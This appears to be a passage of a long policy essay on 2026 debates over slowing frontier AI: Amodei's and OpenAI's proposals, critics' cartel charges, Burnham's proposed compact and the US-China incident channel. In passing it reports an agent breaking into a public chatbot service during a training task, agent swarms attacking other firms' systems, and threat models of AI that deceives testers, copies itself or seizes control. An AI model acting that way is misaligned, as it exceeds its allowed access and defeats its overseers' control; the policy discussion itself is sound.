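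Sam Altman's support was more specific. He said OpenAI would also bring in independent evaluators. *Sam Altman urges caution on AI* (Raj, 2026) summarises a longer post in which he said progress would stay rapid but "should be slower than it otherwise could be". He thought companies' existing safety policies focused too much on the release of finished models and too little on what happens during training. OpenAI now writes a "safety case", an explicit argument that the next step is safe, before any large round of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) that it expects to make a model much more capable.

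Altman most wanted the government's help with international coordination. He told Fortune that even an agreement between the United States and China on shared standards and testing would be a wonderful accomplishment, and suggested it would win Trump and Xi the Nobel Peace Prize (Ma, 2026, *Trump and Xi Jinping would both win the Nobel Peace Prize*). On 21 September, as leaders gathered for the UN General Assembly, OpenAI called for a global coalition on AI safety led by the United States (Ruberry, 2026, *OpenAI calls for global US-led coalition on AI safety*). By then, Satya Nadella, the head of Microsoft, had also backed Amodei.

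OpenAI also slowed some of its own work. In the week before Altman's post, it delayed the launch of a model called Astra to strengthen its safeguards and make sure it met a critical cybersecurity threshold, Gibson reported. That month it also paused training and evaluation of its most capable models, "at a real competitive cost", according to its *People must remain in control of the future*. The pause may have been less voluntary than OpenAI's account suggests. TechCrunch linked it to a series of security incidents, including one in which an agent got into a public chatbot service while working on a training task, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). Altman also postponed selling OpenAI's shares to the public until at least 2027, citing safety.

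Other companies opposed the idea. In August, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Musk of SpaceXAI had each telephoned Trump to oppose a plan for the industry to regulate itself, and their calls ended the plan, according to The New Indian Express. They argued that the new body would entrench the three leading laboratories. Their argument is sound but limited. If a model needs a certificate once it reaches some level of capability, a company already past that level can shape the test and has the staff to pass it. A company still catching up has to stop and apply, so the ranking when the rules begin tends to become permanent.

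Zuckerberg had an obvious stake in this because Meta is trying to catch up with Anthropic and OpenAI, which dominate the frontier. Huang had one too, because he sells chips. But a body run by the market leaders would have a motive to shut out their rivals, regardless of who raises the objection. The objection is weaker against an independent public regulator, and it has no bearing on how dangerous the models are, a question on which Huang and Musk disagree.

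Musk switched sides between August and September, which shows how little the endorsements committed anyone to. Sinha observed that none of them specified a rate at which to slow down, so they required nothing of the people who made them. OpenAI's pause and its safety cases are stronger evidence of commitment because they took time and money.

### The delay and the proposed law

On 30 November, Amodei (2026) returned to the subject in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He began from the idea that the chance of disaster depends on how carefully people build and govern AI. He still thought a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". He wrote that authoritarian states must not develop powerful AI first, that the benefits are large, and that it is possible to build AI safely.

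Amodei then announced that Anthropic had postponed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model. Pretraining would start in January instead of November, a delay of at least six weeks, or later if safety work had not progressed enough. Smaller experiments would continue. He said no incident had prompted the decision. He called six weeks substantial because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. The delay is much shorter than the year or two he had hoped for in September, and forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that it would put off dangerous capabilities by only two or three days.

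Anthropic used the delay partly to move technical staff to security, alignment and monitoring. Dozens had already moved, and more than a hundred were to follow. According to Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks*, the company also fixed over 18,000 security problems in its internal systems, set up restricted computing clusters to make its models harder to steal, and put off the general release of some models until it could detect misuse better.

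Amodei did not think such measures could replace a law. He argued that safety rules should be compulsory, as they are for aircraft and medicines, because a single careless company could endanger the public. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reported that he proposed five principles for legislation that would cover only companies at or near the frontier. Anthropic was already following parts of them, though Diario TI noted that he presented the company's measures as experiments rather than permanent commitments.

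| Principle | What the law would require | What Anthropic does already |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | Companies assess each frontier model when they start to train it and when staff start to use it, as well as at release, and disclose serious incidents | Publishes risk reports |
| Testing and auditing | A government agency or a licensed outsider tests models, and regulators can block release, training or internal use | Works with METR, AISI and the US government's testing centre |
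| Embedded evaluators | Companies give outside evaluators access like an employee's | Has begun to work with such evaluators |
| Speed limit on self-improvement | Companies wait 60 to 90 days before they use a much more capable model to develop the next one | Waits 14 days |
| Pacing the frontier | Regulators stop companies from training or deploying models past set capability thresholds unless safety has improved to match | Delayed pretraining by at least six weeks |

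The speed limit is the most novel of these. Amodei accepts AI as a research aid and wants to prevent only full recursive self-improvement, with no human involved. During the waiting period, a company could use its new model for safety work but not to make the next model more capable, and a qualified agency could extend the wait. Gupta reported in *Anthropic CEO calls for AI ‘speed limits’, delays next frontier model* that Amodei compared the limit to a control rod, which slows the chain reaction in a nuclear reactor. The wait would give researchers time to examine each model, but it would be a slow way to gain time in general. Even if each 60- to 90-day wait delayed progress by its full length, gaining one year would take four to six generations of models.

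Amodei added the condition that federal law should set a minimum and let states go further in most areas. He opposed broad preemption, in which a federal law overrides state laws. He also said that companies that obeyed the rules should still be liable for harm they caused through lack of care, and he asked for tighter controls on chip exports to China.

### How to measure what they want to slow

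OpenAI published its own proposal a few hours after Amodei's essay. Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's president, argued for limits on how intelligent AI becomes relative to people. Amodei mostly treats loss of control as the result of too little care in training and oversight, but Altman and Brockman wrote that even a perfectly aligned system might be beyond human control if it were far beyond human understanding. Under their proposal, the limits could rise as safety methods and human abilities improved, and a company would have to show it had sufficient safeguards before passing each threshold.

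InfoCom reported that they left open who would enforce this and what governments would do. Amodei, by contrast, wanted regulators with the power to stop a company. Both plans depend on thresholds, but Amodei proposed no values for his. OpenAI suggested using perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next piece of a text, alongside other tests. Amodei welcomed this as a step towards a common measure. But OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, admitted that scores are hard to compare between laboratories and do not capture the improvement from letting a model reason step by step. Outsiders also cannot check OpenAI's published scores, because they come from its internal code. Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher and writer, had argued in September that nobody can measure the frontier, though he still preferred pacing to a pause, according to ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk*. Until the measurement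 problem is solved, a regulator could start with evaluators and incident reports, but it could not fairly enforce a limit on the pace of development.

### The shared belief that democracies must lead

The developers who want to slow down are not asking the United States to give up its lead. Anthropic's *2028* (May 2026) describes two scenarios for that year. In one, America tightens its controls on chips, stops Chinese companies from training their models on the outputs of American ones (distillation), and leads by 12 to 24 months. In the other, America fails to act, China catches up, and authoritarian governments shape the rules for AI and use AI to automate repression. Anthropic concludes that democracies must lead.

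Anthropic's case for an American lead rested mainly on computing power. It cited an analysis that expected the Chinese firm Huawei to produce 4 per cent as much total computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2 per cent in 2027. Anthropic also thought a lead would help safety directly, because if Chinese companies were close behind, American ones would feel pressure to release models without prudent testing, and governments would hesitate to regulate. It pointed out that only 3 of 13 leading Chinese laboratories had published any safety evaluations by the previous year. In US government tests, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek complied with 94 per cent of openly malicious requests when testers used a common method of getting round safeguards, compared with 8 per cent for American models.

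Trump's officials could accept nearly all of this, but they disagree with Anthropic about how to use a lead. Trump and Vance treat regulation as a threat to that lead, while Anthropic thinks a lead gives room to be careful. Anthropic also warned against calling the competition a race, because there is no finish line after which one side has won for good. That warning conflicts with Trump's phrase "whoever wins AI, wins", but Amodei repeated the phrase after the White House meeting in September.

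Sinha criticized the combination of slowing down at home and holding China back, drawing on a model of a two-country race by researchers at KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute. In the case that best fits Amodei's assumptions, the leader pauses and the follower sprints to overtake it. Greater fear of a catastrophe would stop the follower from doing this in the model, but a shortage of chips does not increase that fear. Sinha complained that Amodei gave three paragraphs to chips and one sentence to sharing with Beijing evidence of incidents. Amodei could answer that a follower short of chips cannot sprint very far, which leaves more time to persuade it.

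### Permission and liability

David Sacks, Trump's former special adviser on AI, told Altman and Amodei to "go ahead" and slow down. He said he would support that decision if their unreleased models were frightening enough, WYSO reported, but told them to "stop pretending you need anyone else's permission". He also doubted their motives, arguing that a company would face enormous liability claims if its product enabled a truly damaging cyberattack.

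Sacks was largely right that a company doesn't need permission to slow down on its own. OpenAI and Anthropic both held back work that autumn without asking anyone, and Altman said the same weekend that OpenAI had no need to wait for an antitrust exemption or legislation. But a company that slows down alone bears all the losses from doing so and may only hand the lead to a less careful rival. OpenAI complained in November that it was making such decisions without knowing whether other laboratories met comparable standards. An agreement to slow down together may well need the government's permission, and no company can force an unwilling competitor to be cautious.

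Sacks's remark about motives does little to weaken the developers' case. If executives fear ruinous lawsuits over what their models might do, they must think serious harm is possible. A better question is whether liability is a sufficient safeguard. Sinha noted that the swarm attacked third parties rather than OpenAI's customers, so customers had little reason to punish the company by leaving. Courts also act only after the harm, which is too late for the worst outcomes. Amodei's position that a country needs both liability and regulation therefore seems stronger.

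Trump asked when an industry had ever requested ruinous rules. Sinha replied by citing the economist George Stigler, who argued that industries usually acquire regulation and run it for their own benefit. Anthropic, which had first sold shares to the public on 19 November, also saw its share price rise 15.9 per cent on the day Amodei announced the delay and called for legislation. Share prices move for many reasons, but the rise suggests that investors did not expect his rules to ruin the company.

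### Who would gain from the rules

Stigler's theory helps the developers answer Trump, but it also supports critics who suspect a cartel. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* argued that regulation would crush young companies that could not afford to comply. The Blaze's *America doesn’t need Dario Amodei’s permission to build* (2026) made the same point and recalled that Amodei was OpenAI's research director in 2019, when the company withheld the full version of its GPT-2 model for fear that it would be used to produce fake news and spam. GPT-2 now looks primitive, and that false alarm is a reason to ask for evidence when developers warn of danger again. But in 2026 Amodei could point to an attack that had already happened.

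After the November essay, Sacks supported the charge by saying that Anthropic's lobbyists wanted the rules to apply to any model trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> computing operations. Leading models use about a hundred times as many (10<sup>27</sup>), so the threshold would also cover many smaller ones. A start-up that adapted a freely downloadable model of that size would presumably take on the full burden, as OhmyNews' *다리오 아모데이의 AI 속도조절론, 속내는 경쟁자 죽이기?* reported. Anthropic's June 2026 framework did use that threshold, but it covered only developers that also earned over $500 million from AI or spent over $1 billion a year on AI research, which would exclude almost any start-up. Sacks's example is a fair objection only to a bill without the revenue or spending condition.

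The evaluators are a weaker point in Amodei's plan. Anthropic invites and pays its own evaluators, whereas bank examiners work for the supervisor. It hired the consulting firm Accenture for $1 billion over five years, according to The American Conservative. METR says it takes no money from AI companies, but part of its funding comes from Open Philanthropy, whose co-founder now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Amodei's sister. The blogger thezvi, who supports embedded evaluators, wrote in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the companies have not given them everything an employee can see, to protect trade secrets. A public agency that chose and paid the evaluators would remove much of this problem.

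Anthropic's lobbying has also been milder than Amodei's essays. In October the press obtained a draft federal bill that the company had circulated in Congress. It resembled the FRONTIER Act, a compromise bill already before Congress, but with more preemption of state laws and weaker enforcement, according to thezvi's *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*. Charlie Bullock of the legal research group LawAI called it a "pretty reasonable" bill that fell short on rule-making and on emergency powers to shut a model down. He acknowledged that someone who took safety seriously might still limit those powers, for fear that a president would use them against a company he disliked. Anthropic had reason to fear this, because Trump had already boasted of stopping Amodei.

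Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's work with the federal government, replied that any preemption should be narrow and that the company would revise the text. He added, according to thezvi's *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, that some of Amodei's ideas about pacing were too new to put into legal language. Amodei's November essay then supported state laws more firmly than the draft had. What Anthropic's lobbyists support when the new Congress meets in January 2027 will be better evidence of the company's position than either document.

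### Critics who think Anthropic is part of the danger

Some critics believe the warnings but distrust the company that gives them. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agreed with Amodei that commercial competition makes serious harm more likely. But he pointed out that Anthropic was winning that competition, and he did not want the industry to police itself.

On 18 November the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, published a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". According to The Next Web, the signatories included the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the psychologist Steven Pinker, and ranged from safety researchers to people who want AI to develop faster. They accused Anthropic of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organisers also cited Anthropic's February 2026 decision to drop its unilateral commitments to pause. More than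 a thousand people signed within a week.

Amodei's defence is a "race to the top", in which a company that succeeds while behaving responsibly attracts staff and customers, and its rivals then copy its practices. He says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices persuaded them. OpenAI's adoption of embedded evaluators within a day of Anthropic's promise is a good example. But Amodei concedes that a leading company also speeds up the whole field, and METR's estimate suggests that Anthropic's progress has become much faster.

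Amodei also promises that Anthropic would stop if it concluded that nobody could build AI safely. Thezvi found no explanation of why Amodei thinks it can be done, or of how he would notice that he was wrong. The decision stays with Anthropic, which has just sold $81 billion of shares, and without a stated test, outsiders cannot tell whether it should stop.

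## The case for international agreement on human control

A government could take that decision away from companies, but only those in its jurisdiction. The agents that attacked Hugging Face got from one firm's systems into another's over the internet, and a more capable swarm could cross a border just as easily. A country that strictly supervised its own developers would still be exposed to mistakes made elsewhere. This is the main argument for an international agreement, and it is strongest for countries such as Britain, where few companies build frontier models. Andy Burnham called for an agreement in November 2026. Xi Jinping had already used similar words about human control, perhaps for different reasons.

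### Burnham's warning and the Manchester Compact

On 30 November 2026 Burnham appeared before the Liaison Committee, a group of senior MPs who question the prime minister. According to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, he said people might soon have little or no part in developing AI. He called this a tipping point, because AI could then improve itself in ways that nobody fully understood or could be sure of controlling. He relied partly on a letter from AISI, whose experts were "highly uncertain" but thought AI's capabilities could outrun people's ability to oversee them. Two days earlier he had asked Amodei and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind how worried they were about the pace of progress.

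His office wrote that the world was approaching a tipping point, while the Associated Press (2026) quoted him as telling MPs, "We're at the tipping point". The first version implies that there is still some time to prepare, which fits his timetable better.

Burnham asked other countries to agree on four guardrails:

- AI does what people want, and people can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
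- Developers are open about the risks they know of and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check that developers are managing those risks.
- AI serves the public, for instance in science and medicine, and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

The first item on Burnham's list is a result everyone wants, but no government can bring it about just by agreeing to it. The next two are duties that a government could impose on companies, and they would become regulatory safeguards if backed by law. They overlap with what Amodei proposed the same day. The last combines public benefit with the prevention of misuse. Burnham included nothing like Amodei's speed limit on recursive self-improvement, although self-improvement was the danger he had just described. The Associated Press reported that he promised to work for human control "at every level" of AI development, which a negotiator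 could interpret as including such a limit.

Britain will chair the G20, a group of the world's largest economies, in 2027. Burnham wants its leaders to sign a "Manchester Compact" based on these guardrails when they meet in Manchester that year. IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'* gives the dates of the meeting as 27 and 28 November. The G20 suits this purpose because the United States and China both belong to it, but its members act by consensus and their declarations are not legally binding.

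The summit is also a year away. The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* reported that Burnham himself said the world could not wait that long. If a swarm of AI agents could do serious damage by September 2027, as Amodei fears, the leaders will sign the compact too late to prevent it. Burnham proposed starting sooner with technical work. AISI plans to publish details of new international standards before the G20 meets in Miami in December 2026, and companies could adopt such standards before the leaders sign the compact.

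He also set up a Cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair, and offered AISI's expertise to other governments. According to the Associated Press, AISI's annual budget is about eight times that of its American counterpart, which receives about $10 million and is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. AISI's help could be useful to the many governments that might sign a compact but could not test a frontier model themselves.

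Burnham cited a cyberattack to show why the subject was urgent. Hackers had forced the Department for Work and Pensions to take services offline the week before, and he said the speed and nature of the attack indicated that they had used AI tools. He added that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre had received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined. If he is right about the cause, the attack is evidence of misuse, which supports the last of his guardrails but does little to show whether AI is about to escape its developers' control. He told the MPs that it was not "all doom" and that he did not want to be alarmist.

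### Why Britain has no AI bill

Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (December 2026) reported that Burnham wanted international principles to come before a British AI bill, which a parliamentary committee had called for in September. He announced no law on frontier models.

In June 2023 Keir Starmer, then leader of the opposition, said Labour would bring in a "stronger" regulatory framework than Sunak's government, according to Verdict's *UK is unprepared for AI revolution and risks becoming “irrelevant”*. Labour's 2024 election manifesto promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". In LabourList's *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (2025), a contributor from the party complained that the government had introduced no AI bill more than a year after winning.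 The contributor wanted Parliament to outlaw the pursuit of smarter-than-human AI, with AISI as the regulator, and Britain to lead negotiations for a worldwide ban.

By then Labour ministers were talking about AI mainly as a source of growth. In June 2025 Starmer, now prime minister, told an audience of technologists that the country needed to "push past" the debate about AI, referring to fears for jobs (Kirkwood, 2025, *London Tech Week*). Three months later, in *Peter Kyle's Mansion House Speech 2025*, Kyle (2025) went further, saying that AI would be "the defining competitive advantage of this century" and that countries that invested in it while they could would be the economic superpowers of the future. He said Britain should think like the United States, and told the story of Zelenograd, the city where Soviet engineers were ordered to copy an American microchip exactly and fell behind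 as American companies kept inventing new ones.

That speech comes close to the leadership argument and gives prosperity more weight than safety. Kyle didn't deny the dangers, and he had written to MPs in February about risks from the models themselves. But a minister who describes AI as a contest for national advantage has little reason to ask rivals for a common rule. Burnham still speaks of jobs, health care and growth, but he has added the claim that elected governments must secure control before AI develops much further.

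His decision to start with principles and leave law until later has a reasonable defence. Most frontier developers are American. A British law could set conditions for selling a model in Britain, but it could not easily govern how a company trains one in California. If the conditions were strict, the company might keep the model out of Britain, and AISI could lose the cooperation its testing depends on. Common international rules would remove much of this problem.

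Yet a G20 compact would have no police or courts of its own, so each country would have to enforce it through national law, and a British bill would be part of that. Burnham's government is also willing to legislate alone on cyber security. Its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would require providers of essential services, such as hospitals and power companies, to report serious attacks within 24 hours, and would raise the fines for non-compliance. A hospital attacked by an AI agent would then have a legal duty to report it, whereas Burnham only asked AI developers to be "transparent and responsible".

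The case for waiting is strong for limits on the pace of AI development, which need international agreement because a medium-sized country cannot slow the most advanced work alone. It is weak for incident reports and independent checks, which Britain could demand from any company that does business there. Such a law would probably also help Burnham ask other governments for the same.

### What Xi Jinping means by human control

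CNA's *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* reported that Xi, visiting Washington in September 2026, said AI must develop under human control. When he met Trump in Shenzhen on 19 November, he wanted the two countries to prevent AI's security risks together and "ensure that AI remains under human control", according to Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, as quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). Burnham could have said the same, but Xi did not specify which humans should have control, and the Chinese state has reasons to want control of AI that are unrelated to the risk of AI escaping human control.

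China's binding interim measures on generative AI, in force since August 2023, require services to uphold "core socialist values" and forbid content that incites people to overthrow the state. Companies must assess the security of services that could sway public opinion and register the algorithms with the authorities. These rules give officials power over the text and images that models produce for the public, but they are poorly suited to catching a model that deceives its testers or copies itself to another computer.

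Chinese officials and scholars have discussed that danger too. The AI Safety Governance Framework, non-binding guidance that a Chinese standards committee published in 2024, mentions AI that copies itself, acquires resources and tries to seize control from people. Concordia AI's newsletter *AI Safety in China #23* described a 2025 warning from an expert at a leading national security think tank, who feared that people would lose control of AI and that the technology would lead great powers to misjudge one another. In *AI Safety in China #24*, a senior legal scholar called for a comprehensive AI law and wanted the central government to have authority to pause systems that threatened human existence. Beijing could probably stop a Chinese company without such a law, but the scholar evidently considered the existing rules inadequate.

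Few of these experts want to slow AI down. At a forum in Hong Kong in early December 2026, several of them rejected Amodei and Altman's newly renewed calls for a slowdown, according to DonanımHaber's *Çinli uzmanlar, OpenAI ve Anthropic'in yapay zekâyı yavaşlatma çağrısına karşı çıktı*. Gao Wen, a member of a national committee that advises on AI, said that development mattered more than anything else. He would restrict only systems that could exceed the limits of their design or change their own goals. Gong Ke, who directs an institute for AI strategy, recommended following the example of civil aviation, with safety standards and compulsory incident reports. Xue Lan of Tsinghua University thought recursive self-improvement had already begun.

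Amodei agrees with Gong and Xue on both points, and Gao's exception covers much of what Amodei fears. Amodei disagrees with the Chinese experts about how fast AI should be developed, and on this they are closer to Trump. The experts' remarks are still evidence of real concern about loss of control, because they made them while arguing for faster development, when dismissing the danger would have been easier.

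China's diplomatic interests are just as visible. In his 2025 address to APEC, a forum of Pacific economies, Xi promoted a World AI Cooperation Organization that would coordinate development strategies, rules and technical standards. A body that China proposed would give it more influence over those standards than it has while American companies set them. Beijing also wants access to computing power. On 1 December 2026, China's commerce ministry described new American limits on remote access to chips as an attempt to suppress Chinese AI, according to Global Times' *China firmly opposes US ‘business risk advisory’*. In safety talks, Chinese diplomats can present these limits as an obstacle to cooperation.

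Xi's sentence is consistent with a desire for political control, with diplomacy and with fear of runaway AI, and he could sincerely hold all three motives. He risks nothing by saying it, so it is weak evidence by itself. A step that carried some risk for China, such as telling Washington that a Chinese model had escaped, would be much better evidence.

### From Geneva to the incident channel

American and Chinese officials held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva in 2024, and achieved little. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), an American think tank, says the Biden administration brought technical experts to discuss the most extreme risks, while China sent foreign policy specialists who wanted relief from export controls. Carnegie advises Washington to keep refusing any trade of "chips for safety".

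In November of that year, Biden and Xi reached a narrower understanding that people, not AI, should decide whether to use nuclear weapons. This was easier to accept because neither leader would want to hand over that decision anyway, but stating it still gave each side some assurance about the other's intentions. The statement concerned what armed forces may delegate to a machine. It did almost nothing about the wider risk of losing control of AI, since a commercial model could escape from a laboratory even in a country whose military kept full authority over its missiles.

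The governments did not resume formal talks until Trump visited Beijing in May 2026. Guo Jiakun, a spokesman for China's foreign ministry, said afterwards that Trump and Xi had agreed to launch an intergovernmental dialogue on AI, The Standard of Hong Kong reported. Their shared concern at that point was misuse by terrorists and criminal gangs, according to the South China Morning Post's *China and US to hold dialogue on AI governance, Beijing confirms* (2026). Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, also said he wanted to keep powerful models away from "non-state actors" without stifling innovation, and stressed that American companies were cooperating voluntarily, according to remarks transcribed in Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*.

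Chinese specialists were cautiously hopeful. One scholar quoted by Concordia AI thought a sweeping agreement was unrealistic and recommended focusing on narrow topics where both countries faced the same risk. She also argued for a warning system. If an American AI agent malfunctioned and broke into a Chinese power company, Chinese officials would see an intrusion from the United States but could not tell whether anyone had ordered it. A quick call from Washington could keep them from assuming the attack was deliberate and retaliating.

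Bessent proposed such a system on 20 September, when he met the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng at JPMorgan Chase's headquarters in New York. Under his proposal, each country would notify the other of AI incidents that threatened national security, according to LB.ua's *США запропонували Китаю запровадити механізм сповіщення про інциденти зі ШІ* (2026). The negotiators did not discuss American export controls on advanced chips, Infostart's *Az AI-biztonságról is egyeztetett Kína és Amerika a csütörtöki Trump–Hszi csúcs előtt* (2026) reported, so the subject that had overshadowed Geneva did not block these talks. China's commerce ministry called the meeting the first AI dialogue and said it was part of the two countries' trade consultations, according to Yicai's *商务部：在中美经贸磋商机制下 双方就人工智能进行了首次对话* (2026).

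Trump and Xi approved the plan in Washington five days later. They agreed on a dialogue about AI's risks and benefits and a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents. The two governments' texts, quoted in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), are nearly identical, but the White House announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and China's State Council an "AI Dialogue". American officials said both leaders had agreed to use Trump's term, as CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported, but Beijing evidently kept using its own. A few days later, a Chinese spokesperson said China was willing to continue the exchanges (Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026)).

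Neither government said when the channel would open, which incidents would justify using it or what information they would share, according to InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026). By mid-November they had also not said who would staff it or what should happen after an alert, as EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* had warned that without agencies that can evaluate models, set thresholds and follow up, an agreement between leaders yields "a channel rather than a process".

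The channel also depends on what each government knows. Officials in Washington cannot warn Beijing about an escaped model if the company responsible has not told them. A domestic requirement to report incidents, such as the one on Burnham's list, would therefore make the channel more useful, as would some way for each side to judge whether the other is telling the truth.

### What Trump refused in September

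During the same visit, Trump made clear that he did not see the new dialogue as a step towards regulation. *Trump-Xi Summit Yields AI Dialogue, No Agreement* (Mills, 2026) reports that, when asked about rules for advanced AI, he said he would "leave it exactly where it is" and named the Department of Justice as the main guardrail. Jamieson Greer, his trade representative, said the meeting had produced "no specific new AI developments". The White House announced the channel and the dialogue on the same day.

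A hotline is a way to alert a government that something has gone wrong. It does not limit what companies may build, so Trump could accept one without giving up anything he values in American leadership. But accepting one is hard to reconcile with his dismissal of AI's dangers as a hoax two weeks earlier.

In a speech on 10 November, Bessent described a more ambitious programme. He expected the United States and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for "keeping human judgment firmly in command", according to ChinaTechNews' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He thought new kinds of risk would call for more cooperation as AI advanced, and he said neither side should have illusions about their differences.

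### The dialogue due in November

Chinese negotiators had similar subjects in mind. *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, published by Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster, drew on people involved in the talks to list three topics for the November meeting. The first was a common scale of risk, including which model behaviours count as a serious loss of control. The second was how the incident channel would work: what each side must report, how quickly, and what should happen if it does not. The third was bringing more countries into the discussion.

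The first two topics are the best evidence that Chinese officials take loss of control seriously, because in them China names the problem and asks for obligations that would also bind itself. The third suits China's broader diplomacy. Scholars had already done some preparatory work. At an unofficial meeting in Dubai in November 2025, more than 30 American and Chinese participants worked through scenarios to clarify what each side meant by "loss of control", according to *The 13th China–U.S. Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence and International Security Successfully Held* (2025), published by CISS, a security research centre at Tsinghua University.

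It is unclear whether the official meeting took place. *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a report in the Taiwanese newspaper UDN, gave the date as the 27th and said both sides had confirmed it. On 24 November, Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still described the meeting as due that month. Its author, Gilad Abiri, wanted the next round to cover what developers must do before releasing a system. But by 5 December, neither government appears to have announced that the meeting had happened or been postponed. They may have met privately. If they missed the date, that would be an early sign that the dialogue is a lower priority than the leaders' statements suggest.

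### The understanding in Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met in November at the APEC summit in Shenzhen. The next day, Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed that "humans should always be involved" in military decisions made with AI, and that AI should not act autonomously in major military actions. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reported that Bessent counted the agreement among the main achievements of Trump's trip.

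As described, the understanding goes well beyond the 2024 one on nuclear weapons, because it covers all major military operations. But neither side put it in a written statement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. The Chinese foreign ministry's account of the meeting mentioned human control of AI in general but no limit on weapons, as Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* pointed out. Public knowledge of the deal therefore depends on Bessent's account.

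It is also vague about what counts as human involvement, which matters most. A commander might approve a whole operation and let AI choose each target, or might have to confirm every strike, and Bessent did not say which would qualify. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* added that neither government had explained how anyone would monitor compliance. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that without clear limits, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on AI's recommendations. In that case, AI would in effect decide the orders that people sign.

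Both countries are preparing to use more AI in war. Liao said that China's army wanted AI so that it could decide faster than its opponents. On 30 September, Pete Hegseth, the US secretary of war, announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to expand the use of AI and drones (Frudd, 2026, *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’*). The command could obey a rule about human involvement, but its officers would have good reason to want a loose one.

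Trump's own statements that week were mixed. He told reporters that he and Xi had agreed on some "joint guardrails", and told Fox News that both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes". He would not accept rules that destroyed "trillions of dollars of value". In summit remarks quoted by VOA, he opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, called the technology "almost completely good", and then said people had to watch it and be careful. He also repeated his slogan in its new form, "whoever wins SI wins".

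These remarks are friendlier to common rules than anything he said in September. If he meant them, moderate regulation agreed with Xi would go further than a telephone line. Bessent gave a narrower account, separating the military understanding from what he called the race, in which "we must stay ahead". He argued that American laboratories at the frontier were the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. On 16 November, three days before the meeting, the US Commerce Department had further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including those it rents in other countries. The administration seems to treat agreement with China as an addition to the leadership argument, not a replacement for it.

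### The United Nations and the G20 in Miami

António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, has called for coordinated global action since the Bletchley summit. There he said the threat from AI was "more insidious" than Nazism but could be just as dangerous, according to the Star Tribune's *Sunak says agreements at UK summit tip the balance*. In August 2025 the UN General Assembly set up a scientific panel on AI and a regular Global Dialogue on AI Governance. They give smaller countries a voice but cannot make binding rules.

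The European Union has adopted binding law at home, and some of its members also want wider agreements. In 2026 the foreign ministers of China and the Netherlands jointly supported international governance of military AI with a role for the UN, as El Balad's *الصين وهولندا تتفقان على تعزيز التعاون الدولي لتنظيم الاستخدام العسكري للذكاء الاصطناعي* reported. The Netherlands has more influence here than its size suggests because the Dutch company ASML makes advanced chipmaking equipment. The ministers also promised to keep talking about export controls, so China's interests in common rules and in chips appeared in the same statement, much as they had in Geneva.

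Burnham's first chance to test support for his compact comes at the G20 summit at Trump's golf resort near Miami on 14 and 15 December 2026. Trump says Xi will attend, according to AiF's *Трамп заявил, что Си Цзиньпин посетит саммит G20 в Майами* (2026). But the American hosts have narrowed the full group's agenda to trade, energy and finance, and Trump and Xi are to discuss AI regulation at their own meeting (*Trump-Xi-Gipfel in Miami* (2026)). Britain may have to circulate AISI's standards on the sidelines while the United States and China, the two countries that matter most to the compact, discuss AI regulation without Britain.

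## The case for binding law

Companies will have no new legal duties until a legislature creates them, whatever leaders sign in Miami or Manchester. Supporters of binding law often share the developers' fears and welcome talks with China, but they do not want safety to depend on the judgment of a chief executive or a president. These supporters look mainly to Congress because American companies build most frontier models, but Congress had passed no law on frontier safety by early December 2026. California and the European Union already have such laws, and New York's takes effect in January 2027.

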